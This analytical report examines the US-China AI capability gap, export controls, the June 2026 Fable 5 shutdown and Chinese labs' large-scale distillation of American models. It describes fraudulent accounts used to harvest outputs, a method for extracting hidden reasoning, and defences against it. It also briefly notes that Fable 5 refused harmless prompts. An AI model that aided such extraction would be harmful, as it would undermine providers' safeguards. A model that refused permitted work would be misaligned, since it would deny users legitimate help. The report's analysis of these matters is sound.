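Restrictions change how long labs hold models before release, which can make it look as if the trailing side is catching up when it isn't. If a government review adds two months to every American release, the gap by release date eventually falls by two months, even though no lab on either side has become better or worse at building models. If the measured gap falls from seven months to five after such a rule, it is worth first checking how long the new models waited for approval. The two-week delay to GPT-5.6 was far too short to noticeably change the measured gap.

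### Countries that build no frontier model

For users in France, India or Kenya, what matters is the best model they can get, whichever country built it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that the US government has shown it can revoke that access. When Anthropic switched off its models in June, companies that used them through the big cloud platforms lost them too. The legal duty fell on Anthropic, so a second cloud contract would not have helped. Later that month the government exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and Woodward and Rogoyski infer that access can become a bargaining tool. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

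Woodward and Rogoyski think that no country except the United States and China could solve the problem by building its own frontier model. Those two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI and produced all fifty of the top-ranked models. A cluster of 100,000 accelerator chips costs three to five billion dollars. The European Union plans four or five sites of about that size, while one American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 550,000 chips. Countries also can't buy the know-how that the leading labs have built up.

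Epoch's scores support this view. In the September 2026 data, the best model from any other country is the French model Mistral Medium 3.5. It scores 142.5, which is 20 points below Fable 5, or about 17 months of progress.

Woodward and Rogoyski say smaller countries can run other people's models on computers they control. They estimate that this costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs a few million more. A foreign government can't switch off a model run this way, although it will usually be older or weaker than frontier models.

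How much a country loses when it is cut off depends heavily on Chinese models. If the United States had closed only Fable 5 to foreigners, they could have switched to GPT-5.5 Pro and lost less than one point. The table uses Epoch's September data to show what they would have lost, relative to Fable 5, if the United States had closed every American model.

| Best model left | Score | Points lost | Months of progress lost |
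|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (available from July 2026) | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (best Chinese model in June 2026) | 153.6 | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (no Chinese models) | 142.5 | 20.0 | 17 |

The loss is greater for cyber defence than these general scores suggest. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on joint tests of Kimi K3 by the British and American institutes. One test used a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break through. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a foreign bank that lost Fable 5 but kept Opus 4.8 would have lost little help with cybersecurity.

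Woodward and Rogoyski accept that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs and reviewing code, doesn't need a frontier model, and that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings. They worry that attackers may have better models than defenders in the future. The June shutdown is good evidence that access can disappear overnight, but it lasted less than three weeks, too short to show the effects of a long cut-off.

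Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that Chinese open-weight models are a fallback that could be restricted for political reasons. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering limiting their use, an association of small technology companies wrote to the government to defend them, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement two days later. If Washington did restrict Chinese models and pressed its allies to follow, those allies could lose both options at once. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to keep copies of the weights they have lawfully obtained and the hardware to run them.

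### China's restrictions on its own models

Beijing could also cut off the supply. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* counts 23 that concern AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains the proposal for large models. A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or training methods of a model that passes any one of three thresholds:

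- The developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic calculations, to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a public measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

Reports differ on which models the rules cover. The Straits Times reports that the parameter and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. Under that reading, the rules would cover fewer models.

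No Chinese model released by 20 October had crossed the computing threshold, and the largest used about a fifth of that amount. Four had crossed the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. DeepSeek and Z.ai had none that large, but ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed two trillion parameters. The ranking test is the hardest to predict because the draft names no ranking body, and a model could qualify by placing in the top ten on one narrow measure.

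The draft would do little to change the public gap. It would not restrict access through APIs, websites and apps, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), so foreigners could still use the best Chinese models and testers could still score them. The draft would burden countries and companies that want to run the weights themselves, such as the Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. They would have to rely on a service that a Chinese company can withdraw, just as American companies can withdraw theirs. The Chinese government has promised simpler procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licences, and the effect could be small if it grants these licences freely.

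The rules would not cover technology that is already public, which could distort measurements of the gap for a while. According to ChinaTalk, this gives companies a reason to release large models before the draft becomes final. Companies already had to register exports of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement. If Chinese labs release a cluster of models in late 2026, the public gap might narrow only because they held the models back for less time, and a lull in releases might follow.

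Some Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before release. They connect these decisions to the October proposal. The connection is uncertain for Alibaba, which had kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private in September 2025, more than a year before the proposal. Baidu, however, published the weights of a lower-cost model in November.

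Because of its reduced cyber abilities, K3.1 Pro may do worse than its predecessor on hacking tests even though Moonshot's engineers know as much as before. The measured cyber gap with American models would then widen because of a choice about what to release. Testers can switch off an American model's safeguards to see what it can do, but this doesn't work for a model whose developer left the relevant material out of its training, a method that Xiaojian Li of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI recommends for open-weight models. Cyber scores from late 2026 onward are therefore a poor guide to the underlying gap between the two countries.

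## Estimate what rivals lose when they cannot use the leading model

When a Chinese lab can no longer use the best American model, its loss depends on how much it was gaining from all American models and how much of that gain only the missing model could provide. Estimates of the total gain range from very little to about seven months of progress. When one company withdraws one model, the loss is usually far smaller than the total gain, because the other American models are still on sale.

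### How a follower learns from a stronger model

Suppose a Chinese lab wants its model to get better at repairing software. Its engineers collect many faulty programs, ask an American model to fix them, and save every answer. They can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out. If the American model works as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself with tools, they also save the record of each file it opened, edit it made and test it ran.

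The engineers then discard the bad answers, for instance by running the repaired programs and keeping those that pass their tests, and train the student model on the remaining answers. The student repeatedly predicts the next word of the teacher's solution, and the training software adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's next word more likely. After billions of words, the student repairs programs in much the same way as the teacher.

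After the copying stage, the student model goes through reinforcement learning (RL). It attempts new problems, and the training software reinforces whatever it did in its successful attempts. The stronger model can also help by grading these attempts. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which would let the grades serve as rewards.

RL takes a lot of computing power because most attempts at a hard problem fail. A hypothetical model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries needs about a thousand attempts to produce one success to learn from. A stronger model that can solve the problem supplies a worked solution in one request. If copying such solutions raises the weaker model's success rate to one in five, its RL needs only about five attempts per success. American labs now use more than half of their computing power for RL and related techniques,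 up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times, so copying a stronger model's solutions has become more valuable.

Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models gives a rough idea of how much computing power a lab can save by training a model on a stronger one. A student model that tried problems itself and learned from a teacher model's corrections scored 74.4% on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, using about a tenth of the computing power that reinforcement learning needed. A student that only copied finished answers scored 55.0%. But Alibaba owned the teacher and could see the probability it assigned to every possible next word, while a lab that uses Claude through an API gets only the text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a student's gains are also limited by how many outputs the lab can collect and how much computing power it has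 to train on them.

### DeepSeek's experiments with R1

The best public data on how much a student learns come from DeepSeek's work on R1. DeepSeek trained the small models it published alongside R1 on about 800,000 examples that R1 had produced. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the total at about four billion tokens, or around 5,000 per example (a token is a word or part of one). The students in the table started as versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. MATH is another set of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The sizes count only the parameters a model uses at any one step.

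| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model scored about nine-tenths as high as R1 on AIME and GPQA. The smallest still did well on MATH but scored nearly two-thirds lower than R1 on AIME, so a student model needs a certain size to learn the harder skills. A later study reported by the Hindustan Times also used 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model and raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

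Converting such scores into a saving in computing power is much harder. Epoch AI calculates that distillation replaced several times the student's pre-training compute on GPQA, and hundreds of times or more on MATH. The difference suggests that a student can look strong on the skills it copied and weak elsewhere. Epoch uses other cases to assess broader ability. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, partly because of distillation. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can substitute for several times more computing power, though probably not ten times more.

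DeepSeek trained its student models on R1's complete reasoning. A lab copying an American model from abroad lacks this advantage because American companies now hide most of their models' reasoning.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, produced the most widely quoted estimate of how much distillation helps China. According to ChinaTalk, IFP puts the top American labs' computing power at about 16 times that of the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. IFP then uses evidence such as the R1 experiments to estimate that distillation lets the Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months.

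The arithmetic is easier to test if it is written as a formula:

lead in months = months per doubling × number of doublings in the compute ratio

A factor of 16 is four doublings, so 13 months is 3.25 months per doubling. Recovering 6.5 months therefore equals two doublings, which fits 80,000 Hours' comparison to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Other estimates imply different values for a doubling of computing power. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to be only three to six months behind with a fifth of America's computing power. If computing power explained the whole lag, each doubling would be worth about two months. IFP's own earlier figures imply a higher value. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, put the compute advantage at ten times and the lead at eight months, and wrote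 that countering distillation could add about seven more. If computing power alone explained the resulting 15-month lead, each doubling would be worth about 4.5 months. They took the seven months from an American industry estimate, and the industry has an interest in a high number.

The table keeps the 16-fold advantage and varies the other two assumptions.

| Months per doubling | Lead from compute alone | If distillation is worth twice the compute | If it is worth four times the compute |
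|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | Recovers 2, leaving 6 | Recovers 4, leaving 4 |
| 3.25 (IFP) | 13 months | Recovers 3.25, leaving 9.75 | Recovers 6.5, leaving 6.5 |
| 4.5 | 18 months | Recovers 4.5, leaving 13.5 | Recovers 9, leaving 9 |

Before the June order, the measured gap was six to eight months. IFP's assumptions fit that gap, but so does the top row, where distillation is worth only two months. The bottom row, where it is worth nine, also fits if we include ChinaTalk's extra two months for models that American labs hold back. So we can't tell from the measured gap whether distillation is worth two months or nine. Its value depends mostly on how much computing power it replaces, and the evidence for that is a handful of experiments on small models.

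The compute ratio doesn't change how much distillation recovers. If the ratio is ten instead of 16, the lead from compute falls to just under 11 months, but distillation worth a fourfold increase in compute still recovers 6.5 months. China would then be only about four months behind, which is less than most general measurements of the gap.

ChinaTalk suspects that fast-following as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because Chinese labs also benefit from published ideas and cheaper data. This is plausible but doesn't fit easily with IFP's numbers. The 13-month American lead from computing power, less 6.5 months for distillation, already equals the measured gap, so any further help should have brought Chinese labs closer than they are. If ChinaTalk is right, either the lead from computing power is larger than IFP thinks, American labs have other advantages that cancel the extra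 help, or distillation is worth less than 6.5 months.

Saif Khan, now at the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, gave the Hindustan Times a similar estimate, saying that the gap could almost double without distillation. The article puts the gap at three to six months, so losing distillation could add slightly less than that. Khan co-wrote IFP's August report, so his estimate doesn't independently confirm IFP's.

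### How much Chinese labs have collected

Most of the figures on the collection of model outputs come from Anthropic, which wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation. In February 2026 it reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google reported such campaigns too, but Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, called Anthropic's account the most detailed.

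Of the three labs, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. In June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million, over about six weeks from 22 April, to operators linked to Alibaba, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. In its September report, Anthropic counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months, including 151 million from Alibaba in three months.

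The counts work out to about 640,000 messages a day from Alibaba in the spring campaign and about 1.7 million a day in the September figures. Alibaba may have collected faster, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting the activity. SCSP treats all the earlier counts as unverified allegations by the provider.

The American government broadly supports the companies. In September the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI named six Chinese firms that had taken billions of tokens from American models, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million, saying it left out the true cost of the distilled data. China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said American companies had extensively distilled Chinese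 models, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports one such case, in which the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

These figures are good evidence that Chinese labs wanted Claude's outputs enough to go to a lot of trouble for them, but much weaker evidence of what the labs gained.

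### What the defences have changed

Anthropic and OpenAI both hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be extracting data. In August someone found a way to get at the hidden reasoning, and the companies have since moved to block it. According to ChinaTalk, they now also check any reasoning that a customer passes back through the API. OpenAI says testers who tried to recover hidden reasoning used to succeed 54% of the time and now succeed less than 1% of the time. Anthropic charges for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses to answer them.

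Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, possibly at a cost of 5 to 7% of its revenue. It expects attackers to find ways round them. The company can count only the campaigns it detects, so if a distiller learned to look like an ordinary customer, the measured harvest would fall even though the distiller was still collecting data.

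Even a real cut of 99% might leave a useful amount of data. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million messages is about 1.5 million. At 10,000 tokens each, the low end of a common estimate, they would contain 15 billion tokens, nearly four times what DeepSeek used to train the R1 student models. The tokens would be worse, though, because most of the reasoning would be missing.

Followers can replace some of what is missing. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved a great deal. Distillers also buy logs of other people's conversations with American models. Those conversations are real use, so they don't look like distillation. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives for distillation.

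There are early signs of an effect. Tom's Hardware, citing a report in The Information, writes that DeepSeek is struggling with the new defences and that the gap, now three to six months, could grow to about nine. The overlap with the new chip rules weakens this evidence too, and the nine-month figure is a projection.

### The case that distillation matters less

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, responded to Anthropic's February disclosure in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, and agreed that this amount could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. The comparable part of Olmo 3's training data had about 20 billion tokens.

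Lambert doesn't think we can learn much from volume, however. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly make the student worse. Working out how to mix them into training is itself a research problem, so a lab that does it well has had to develop real skill.

Lambert's main objection is that Claude's answers can prepare a student model for RL but can't replace RL itself. Most of the computing power in RL goes to generating attempts, which have to come from the model being trained. He therefore doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese labs' post-training, or that anyone can easily express its effect in months. He also doubts that relying on distillation means they must stay in second place, since Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, a lead he largely credits to good distillation from Opus.

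DeepSeek's work supports a stronger version of the argument. Alongside R1, it trained a model by RL alone, starting from a pre-trained model with no worked examples. The model learned to reason, though less efficiently and with some odd habits. So a lab without a teacher can still get started by letting its model make many attempts, training on the few that succeed and repeating. It could also pay human experts for worked solutions. American labs spend billions of dollars on these through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, and China has no shortage of experts. Once RL is under way, the difficult parts are finding varied practice tasks, checking answers reliably and keeping the system running, and a lab has to solve those for itself.

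All of this shows that Chinese labs would keep improving without the outputs of American models, but not that they would improve as fast. Training without a teacher model takes more computing power, which Chinese labs are short of, and hiring experts takes time. Lambert himself describes API access as a shortcut to more compute. His objections are a good reason to distrust a figure as precise as 6.5 months, but they are compatible with a loss of several months.

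Some arguments that rivals depend on copying the leading model are weaker than they look. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a cycle of copying and release explains China's steady lag of a few months since early 2025 better than independent innovation does. Epoch AI offers a simpler explanation, as a weak guess, which is that the gap in computing power hasn't changed much either. FuneralAI's *Open Models are the United Front of AI* observes that Chinese models with scores near Fable 5's appeared only after Fable 5 did. But models from a lab that is behind would appear later even without copying, and Kimi K3 came out about five weeks after Fable 5, too soon for Fable's answers to have shaped much of it.

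ByteDance's case is closer to an experiment. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff to stop distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he argued that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake anyone. The Information gave a different motive, fear of angering the White House. The Hindustan Times reported that Zhang acknowledged the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. This is one executive's judgement about one company, but he was in a position to know, and the admission counted against his own policy.

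### Why coding agents are harder to protect

Hiding a model's reasoning works best when the reasoning is all that a follower wants, as with a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number. Coding agents reveal much more. When a developer uses Claude to work on a program, the instructions to edit files and run tests have to reach the developer's computer. ChinaTalk points out that this leaves the whole sequence of actions visible. A follower can run the finished code to check that it works, train on the successful sequences and continue with reinforcement learning.

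This answers part of Lambert's objection, because the copied actions give RL a better starting point without replacing it. The Chinese labs also seem to have sought such actions. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges focused on agentic coding, Alibaba targeted software engineering and long tasks, and Anthropic accused Xiaomi of harvesting its customers' coding sessions. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese models also come closest to American ones in coding.

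The last point is ambiguous, however. Chinese labs might have done well at coding anyway, because automatic tests make it one of the easiest skills to improve by RL without a teacher model. The new defences may help to distinguish the effect of distillation from that of RL. If distillation matters a lot, Chinese models should lose more ground in skills where the hidden reasoning was the most valuable thing to copy than in coding, where much of the useful record remains visible.

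The labs that lack data may not be the ones that depend most on distillation. The blog Interconnected argued that independent start-ups distil because they lack data, while the technology giants can draw on their other businesses. It noted that Anthropic had not caught the giants distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign of all, so companies with plenty of data are evidently still tempted to distil.

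### What followers can learn without access

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The American part includes distillation, but also training environments that Chinese labs buy, researchers who return from American companies, espionage, smuggled chips and the help that Chinese developers get from using American models in their work. A withdrawal takes away the last of these along with distillation. An engineer who used the model to write code or design experiments has to switch to another one. The other channels stay open.

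Published and partly published ideas spread quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, with few technical details, yet several labs built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power. Epoch AI describes a similar case in biology, where a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. The team knew only the outline of the system's design, and its version scored about 80% on a test where the original scored 90%.

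Knowing that something can be done helps a lab decide where to invest, even if it doesn't know the details. According to a source quoted in AI Under Heaven, DeepSeek was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and without ChatGPT it would probably be working on self-driving cars. Withdrawing a model doesn't take this knowledge away from rivals. A lab can keep it from them only by never announcing the model, and then only until somebody leaks it.

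Researchers carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Specialist companies sell training data and RL environments (practice settings such as a simulated software project with automatic tests), which are later available at a discount. ChinaTalk illustrates the value of this discount with two hypothetical labs that are identical except that one waits a few months and pays a tenth of the price. That lab gets the same training results and can spend the savings on something else.

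Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. A lab that understands a new method still has to try it out and then train a model with it, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. The richer labs also learn from the poorer ones, especially when the poorer ones publish their work.

### How much of this a restriction takes away

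Three things limit what a follower can lose from a restriction. If the best remaining teacher is one month behind the withdrawn model, the follower loses roughly a month of teaching at most. If the model, or one just as good, is on sale again after two months, the follower has waited two months at most. And it can't lose more than it was gaining from distillation in the first place. A rough ceiling is therefore the smallest of the three:

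greatest loss = the smallest of
- the months of progress between the withdrawn model and the best teacher left
- the months until an equal model is on sale
- the total value of distillation in months

The table applies this to several cases, using Epoch's scores at 14 points a year and IFP's 6.5 months for the total value. The last three cases are hypothetical.

| Restriction | Best teacher left | What sets the ceiling | Greatest loss |
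|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 only, from June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 0.8 points lower | Small margin | 0.7 months |
| Fable 5.2 only, from 16 November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, five points lower | GPT-6.2 Astra on sale the next day | Almost nothing |
| Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, for six months | GPT-6 Astra, five points lower | Margin | 4.3 months |
| Every new American model, held back six months longer | Models six months older | Length of the delay | 6 months |
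| All American models, closed to Chinese labs for good | None | Total value of distillation | 6.5 months |

When a company withdraws a single model, what rivals lose depends mostly on whether they can still use models from other American labs. According to Help Net Security, Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of 2026, so at least one leading Chinese lab was learning from two companies at once, and from models below the very top. Labs that distill these models use systems that route requests across several providers, depending on which are available. Distillers clearly prefer the newest model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. But a lab that can switch models that quickly could also move to another provider within a day if the newest model were withdrawn.

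The leading model's margin can be larger for a particular skill than it is overall. In February, Lambert thought no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at navigating agentic tasks. Losing access then would have hurt a lab working on agents more than the model's overall score suggested. He expected other models to catch up within months.

Resellers matter when a lab restricts a model without switching it off. If Anthropic refuses Chinese customers but sells to everyone else, some outputs will still reach China through the grey market, and the loss will be below the ceiling. If the company switches the model off for everyone, resellers can't supply new outputs, but distillers still have whatever they collected earlier, and some resellers sell their users' old prompts and answers as training data. A release to a few approved partners falls in between, since each partner's account could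 leak but the company has far fewer accounts to watch.

The dispute over the total value of distillation matters little for the first two cases in the table but a great deal for the last three. If the total is only two months, closing every American model to Chinese labs would set them back by at most two months, well short of the half year a government might hope to gain.

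## Estimate what the restriction costs the leader and whether rivals can use the opening

A restriction narrows the underlying gap only if it slows the leader's research more than its rivals' research. A short withdrawal of one model would probably delay the leader's research by days rather than months. A long restriction on every American lab could cause a much longer delay, but Chinese labs would still need chips to take advantage of it, and chips became harder for them to get in November 2026.

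### What a withdrawal costs the lab

#### Revenue

A frontier lab spends nearly everything it earns. Anthropic expected about $10.9 billion in revenue and about $559 million in operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Government Order*. A lasting fall in sales would therefore soon force the company to raise more money or spend less on chips and researchers.

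The June shutdown was too short to do that. Channel 24's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів* reports data from Ramp, a payments company, on 70,000 American businesses. After Fable 5 returned, it levelled off at 11% of these businesses' spending on Anthropic's products. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in July. Losing 11% of that for the 18 days of the shutdown would have cost about $350 million, roughly a tenth of the price of a cluster of 100,000 accelerator chips. The real loss was probably smaller, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic directed its users to the still-available Claude Opus 4.8.

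Losing customers permanently would cost Anthropic more. Its annual revenue fell $15 billion short of the $80 billion investors had expected by July. But Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed the shortfall to the quality of OpenAI's newest model and to Fable itself. GPT-5.6 was also much cheaper to use. Revenue that moves from Anthropic to OpenAI still funds American research, so the shift matters much less for the national comparison than for Anthropic.

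Lost revenue also takes time to affect research. Labs commit to chips and data centres well in advance, so a bad quarter would mostly affect training runs several quarters later.

#### Investors

A lab can cover lost sales by raising money, unless the restriction also frightens investors. In June, Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* pointed out how hard it is to take a company public at nearly $1 trillion while one of its key products is off the market. By October, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO* put the possible valuation at $2 trillion, so any doubts investors had in June didn't keep the expected price from doubling.

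Anthropic's share prospectus lists the shutdown as a risk. The warning of "material revenue losses" quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) concerns a dispute in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. For actions like the June order, the prospectus warns of damage to the company's reputation among customers, employees and investors. Companies routinely list such risks before selling shares, so this warning is weak evidence that the damage occurred.

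#### User feedback

Users find faults that a lab's own testers miss. Developers discovered Fable 5's hidden safeguards within hours of its launch, as AI Central's *Grounded* recounts, and others found that it refused harmless prompts. Anthropic apologised for the hidden safeguards within two days.

A lab that withdraws a model stops getting such reports. The loss would show up in the next round of post-training, some months later. It is hard to quantify, but it was probably small in June because Anthropic kept selling all its older models and customers kept finding faults in them.

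#### Foreign staff

The June order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable and Mythos. The ban could slow research from the first day, since the company's researchers relied on both models.

American labs employ many researchers from abroad. According to a figure Qian cites, 35.7% of top AI researchers in the United States come from China. This gives only a rough idea of how many researchers an order like this could affect, because it includes some who are now American citizens and leaves out those from other countries.

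Suppose a third of a lab's researchers lose a tool that had doubled their output. Over 18 days they do nine days' worth of their usual work, and the lab as a whole loses three days of work. If the ban lasted six months, the lab would lose one month. The loss grows as models do more of the research, so a similar order in 2027 could do more damage than the one in June 2026.

### A delayed release

Holding back a finished model affects the two gaps differently. Suppose American labs are nine months ahead in what they have built but hold each model two months longer than Chinese labs do, so the public gap is seven months. Then a new rule makes all American labs hold every model for another six months.

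For half a year, American customers get nothing new while Chinese labs continue to release models. If the Chinese labs keep their usual pace, the public gap shrinks by one month each month until one month is left. The underlying gap stays at nine months because the American labs are still building at full speed.

The Chinese labs may not keep their usual pace, however, because they also have to wait six months longer for each American model they want to learn from. Any progress they lose widens both gaps:

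public gap = 9 + months rivals lose − 8

underlying gap = 9 + months rivals lose

Rivals would lose this progress over time. The table, which gives the public gap in months, assumes that they continue at full speed for three months, using what they have already collected, and then at half speed until they have lost the amount shown at the top of the column.

| Months after the rule | Rivals lose nothing | Rivals lose 2 months | Rivals lose 6 months |
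|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 12 | 1 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 15 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The outcome depends on how much progress rivals lose, because the rule fixes the extra holding time and a different starting gap would shift every figure by the same amount. The public gap recovers fully only if rivals lose a month of progress for every month of extra holding, as in ChinaTalk's hypothetical. If distillation saves Chinese labs only two months, which is also consistent with the evidence, the public gap stays at about three months.

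The underlying gap ends at nine, 11 or 15 months, so it never falls below where it started. ChinaTalk's conclusion that a delay preserves the American lead is therefore much better supported for what the labs have built than for what people can buy. The conclusion depends on the American labs continuing to use their unreleased models and pay for research while they lose sales.

Six months after the rule, the public gap is down to 2.5 months whether rivals eventually lose two months or six. Someone who measured it then would probably conclude that the delay had erased most of the lead, but if rivals do lose six months, the gap returns to seven months within the next nine.

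### Slower development

A cap on computing power would reduce the underlying gap directly. The Institute for Progress figures imply that each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months of lead, so halving the American labs' compute would cost roughly that much. More generally:

months lost = months per doubling × log₂(1 / share of compute kept)

The table includes the lower and higher values for a doubling that other estimates imply. These are back-of-the-envelope figures, not published forecasts.

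| Share of compute kept | 2 months per doubling | 3.25 months | 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.25 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 4 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 10.8 | 14.9 |

If the underlying lead is nine months, halving American compute would reduce it to just under six at the middle value. ChinaTalk also argues that labs could give up a large share of their chips and lose less ground than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute the last one took.

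The formula can also be used to estimate how lost revenue affects research. The $350 million estimate for the June shutdown is about 0.5% of Anthropic's annual revenue. If the company's compute fell by the same proportion, it would lose less than a day of progress. Even a permanent loss of 11% would set it back only about two and a half weeks. But a lab that stops serving a model can also use some of the freed chips for research, and a lasting 10% increase in research compute would advance its progress by about two weeks. It is therefore unclear whether withdrawing one model slows the lab at all.

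#### What the calculation leaves out

A cut in compute would shorten the lead by 3.25 months gradually, because the labs would still have the models they had already trained. The loss would come as later training runs finished late or produced weaker models.

The calculation also assumes that Chinese labs keep their pace. If American progress slowed, these labs would have less to copy and would probably slow down too, so the lead would shrink by less than calculated.

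AI that speeds up AI research could instead increase the leader's loss from a restriction. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for tighter chip controls, labs with more compute can run more experiments and discover better algorithms, and this advantage grows as models do more of the research. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build the next generation. If so, a lab that loses compute also loses some of the AI help that would have sped up its later work, and an estimate of its loss based on past progress is too low.

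Modelling by the AI Futures Project suggests that the delay a restriction causes depends heavily on which activity stops. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes requiring labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop later ones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median delays that the project's model predicts.

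| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait before each improved model can help with research | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

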